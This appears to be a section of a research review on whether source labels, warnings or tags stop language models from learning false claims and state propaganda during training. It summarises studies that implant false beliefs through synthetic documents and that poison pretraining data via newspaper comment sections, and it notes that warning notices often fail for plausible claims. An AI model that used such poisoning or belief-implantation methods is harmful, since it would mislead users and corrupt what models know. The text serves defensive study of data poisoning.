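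A web address can also point to the wrong source. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could get text into pretraining data through public discussion sections. If someone pasted a Russian ministry's claim into the comments under a newspaper article, the claim would carry the newspaper's address.

Ahdritz and Kleiman, who tested models' media literacy, suggest this kind of training as one possible way to improve models' judgement of sources, but they haven't tried it.

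### Documents marked as false

A notice that a document is false should be easier for a model to use than a web address. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such notices in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false beliefs in models. They say a model believes a claim if it answers as if the claim were true, uses it in other tasks and defends it when challenged.

For each of 24 false claims, researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook pages. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set of documents, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, when it actually joined.

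The models came to believe most of the claims after training. Telling a trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense weakened its belief only slightly.

The researchers then added notices to the training documents. The simplest said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. When asked whether these documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised that they were false. Training on the documents still implanted the plausible claims about as well as it had without the notices. The table shows the results for each version.

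| What the training text contained | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Documents with a general notice that they were false | Weaker for absurd claims only |
| Documents with a notice that also identified the false parts | Weaker for absurd claims only |
| Documents with a notice that they were fakes from "Makebelievistan" | Weaker for absurd claims only |
| Chats with a notice in the user's message or the model's reply | Weaker for absurd claims only |
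| Documents with an instruction to pretend the claim was true | Prevented for absurd claims, and weaker on some tests for the others |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend the claim was true | Prevented for every kind of claim |

The researchers removed the instruction to pretend before testing the models. They think the method worked because the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers. The method might suit reports from some state media. For example, a developer could turn a TASS report into a chat in which the model has to answer as TASS would, though the study didn't test roles of this kind.

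The researchers also varied the sources that the documents cited. Models believed the claims about equally strongly whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Even a plain denial may not reliably stop a model from absorbing a claim. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when it was asked who the alias was, but not when it was asked about details such as the country where the person had lived.

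### False training text and later decisions

A developer might check whether a warning or tag has worked by asking the model about the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Misinformation Without Triggers* why one direct question isn't enough. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching copies on the true capitals.

They then used each model's knowledge to play a guessing game. The board has eight cities, including the capital of a given country. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, and uses the answers to choose a city. The program never changes, so any difference in its choices must come from the model's answers.

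After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. But the game ended with the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with the matching copies. Training on false statements also caused other mistakes. With Gemma 2 9B, the program chose the right card 62% of the time, compared with 88% for the copy trained on true statements. The false capital accounted for less than half of that difference.

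Direct questions did not reveal all of the damage. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so these cases would have passed a direct check. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice changed from the right capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the next smallest model.

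Correcting a model restored its direct answers but not always its decisions. In one experiment, training on true statements brought a model's direct answers back to at least 96% correct, but it chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A copy that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. The 10.8% figure comes from three runs of one model whose training had replaced the true statements with false ones. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the model scored 82.7% after correction.

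Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, models wrote 36 accounts of the fires, 15 of which included the claim that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in three of 36 accounts after training on corrected posts, and in one of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

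The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in seven of 12 answers, while passages with the wrong number, 183, but the correct legal wording led to none. A model trained on Russian state media could likewise learn to describe a capture as a liberation, even if the articles got every place and date right, and asking it who holds Volnoye wouldn't reveal this.

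### Why the results differ

In their experiments with tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether one source's claims had less effect than another's. Slocum and colleagues, who used notices, instead tested whether a model accepted a claim after reading 40,000 documents that supported it. A model could give each marked document less weight and still accept the claim after reading enough of them.

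Without notices, a claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The Pravda network had about 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl, but they covered many claims and were a tiny part of the archive, so they may have had much less effect.

Models also had more evidence that the tags were informative than that the notices were. In the first stage of the tag experiment, the model saw about 1,000 people under each tag, and the tag helped it predict the answers about them. Each model in the notice experiment saw the notices with only one false claim, and no other training text showed that claims with such notices turn out to be false. The model could predict the documents well by learning the claim and ignoring the notice.

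*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence that training on more claims helps a model generalize to new ones. To make a model accept any claim placed inside a particular tag, the researchers trained it on documents about many false claims, each with the relevant claim in the tag, and then tested it on new claims. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new claims as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Similar training could perhaps teach a model to doubt claims in a different tag, but the researchers tested only acceptance. Their tag was also in the prompt when the model answered, as a source's name would be in search results. A claim learned in pretraining has no such tag when a user asks about it.

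A marker may also change when a model mentions a claim but not how much the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues' standard method put a meaningless marker before every training document. Like the training with web addresses, it didn't teach the model to predict the marker. The marker made models less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but hardly weakened their belief in it. Web addresses could have the same limitation.

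The stage of training may matter too. The experiments with notices started from a finished chatbot, which can already play a role on request, and the instruction to pretend worked best in chats. That instruction might not work in pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an assistant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find a weak version of their effect in a tiny model trained from scratch, but only on number puzzles.

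Larger models probably won't solve the problem by themselves. They distinguished the reliable and unreliable tags better, but they held implanted false beliefs at least as strongly as smaller models did.

Notices worked best on absurd claims, which the models already had reason to reject. But false claims about a war are often plausible. If an army has already taken 20 villages, for example, a false report that it has taken another is easy to believe.

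### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a current model on real outlets' reports about a real war and then tested whether it had learned which outlets to doubt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, come closest in their choice of outlets, but they didn't train any models. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that one of 132 real news outlets had given a certain figure, and measured how far its answer moved.

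The models changed their answers about as much for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones. An outlet's popularity affected them roughly twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets. The questions covered subjects such as trivia and economic statistics, and the researchers made up the figures they attributed to the outlets. Their public dataset includes about 280,000 further questions for training, which they haven't used themselves.

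An experiment on a war could start with claims that later evidence has settled, such as who held a town on a certain date. Researchers would collect reports of these claims from TASS, the Ukrainian state agency Ukrinform, Reuters and others, and remove the copies. They would train a model on the reports together with the later evidence, then on reports of newer claims without that evidence. They would then ask the model about the newer claims without naming an outlet. The model would need to predate the newer claims so it couldn't already know the answers.

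Several copies of the model, each with different training text, would help to explain the result:

- **Real names:** Every report names its outlet and the official or witness who made the claim.
- **Shuffled names:** The same names appear on reports at random, so they say nothing about reliability.
- **Swapped names:** TASS and Reuters exchange names throughout. If the model still favours Reuters, it is relying on what it learned in pretraining and not on the new evidence.
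- **Warnings:** Reports by state media carry a general notice that they may be false.
- **Removal:** The training text leaves out state media altogether.

The test questions should include true claims by each government, especially admissions. They should also include requests for briefings and for decisions that depend on the facts, such as whether a road is safe to use. Grading should cover the wording of the answers as well as the facts.

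University researchers could run this experiment by further training an open-weight model. Only companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could test whether the same method works in the pretraining of a leading chatbot.
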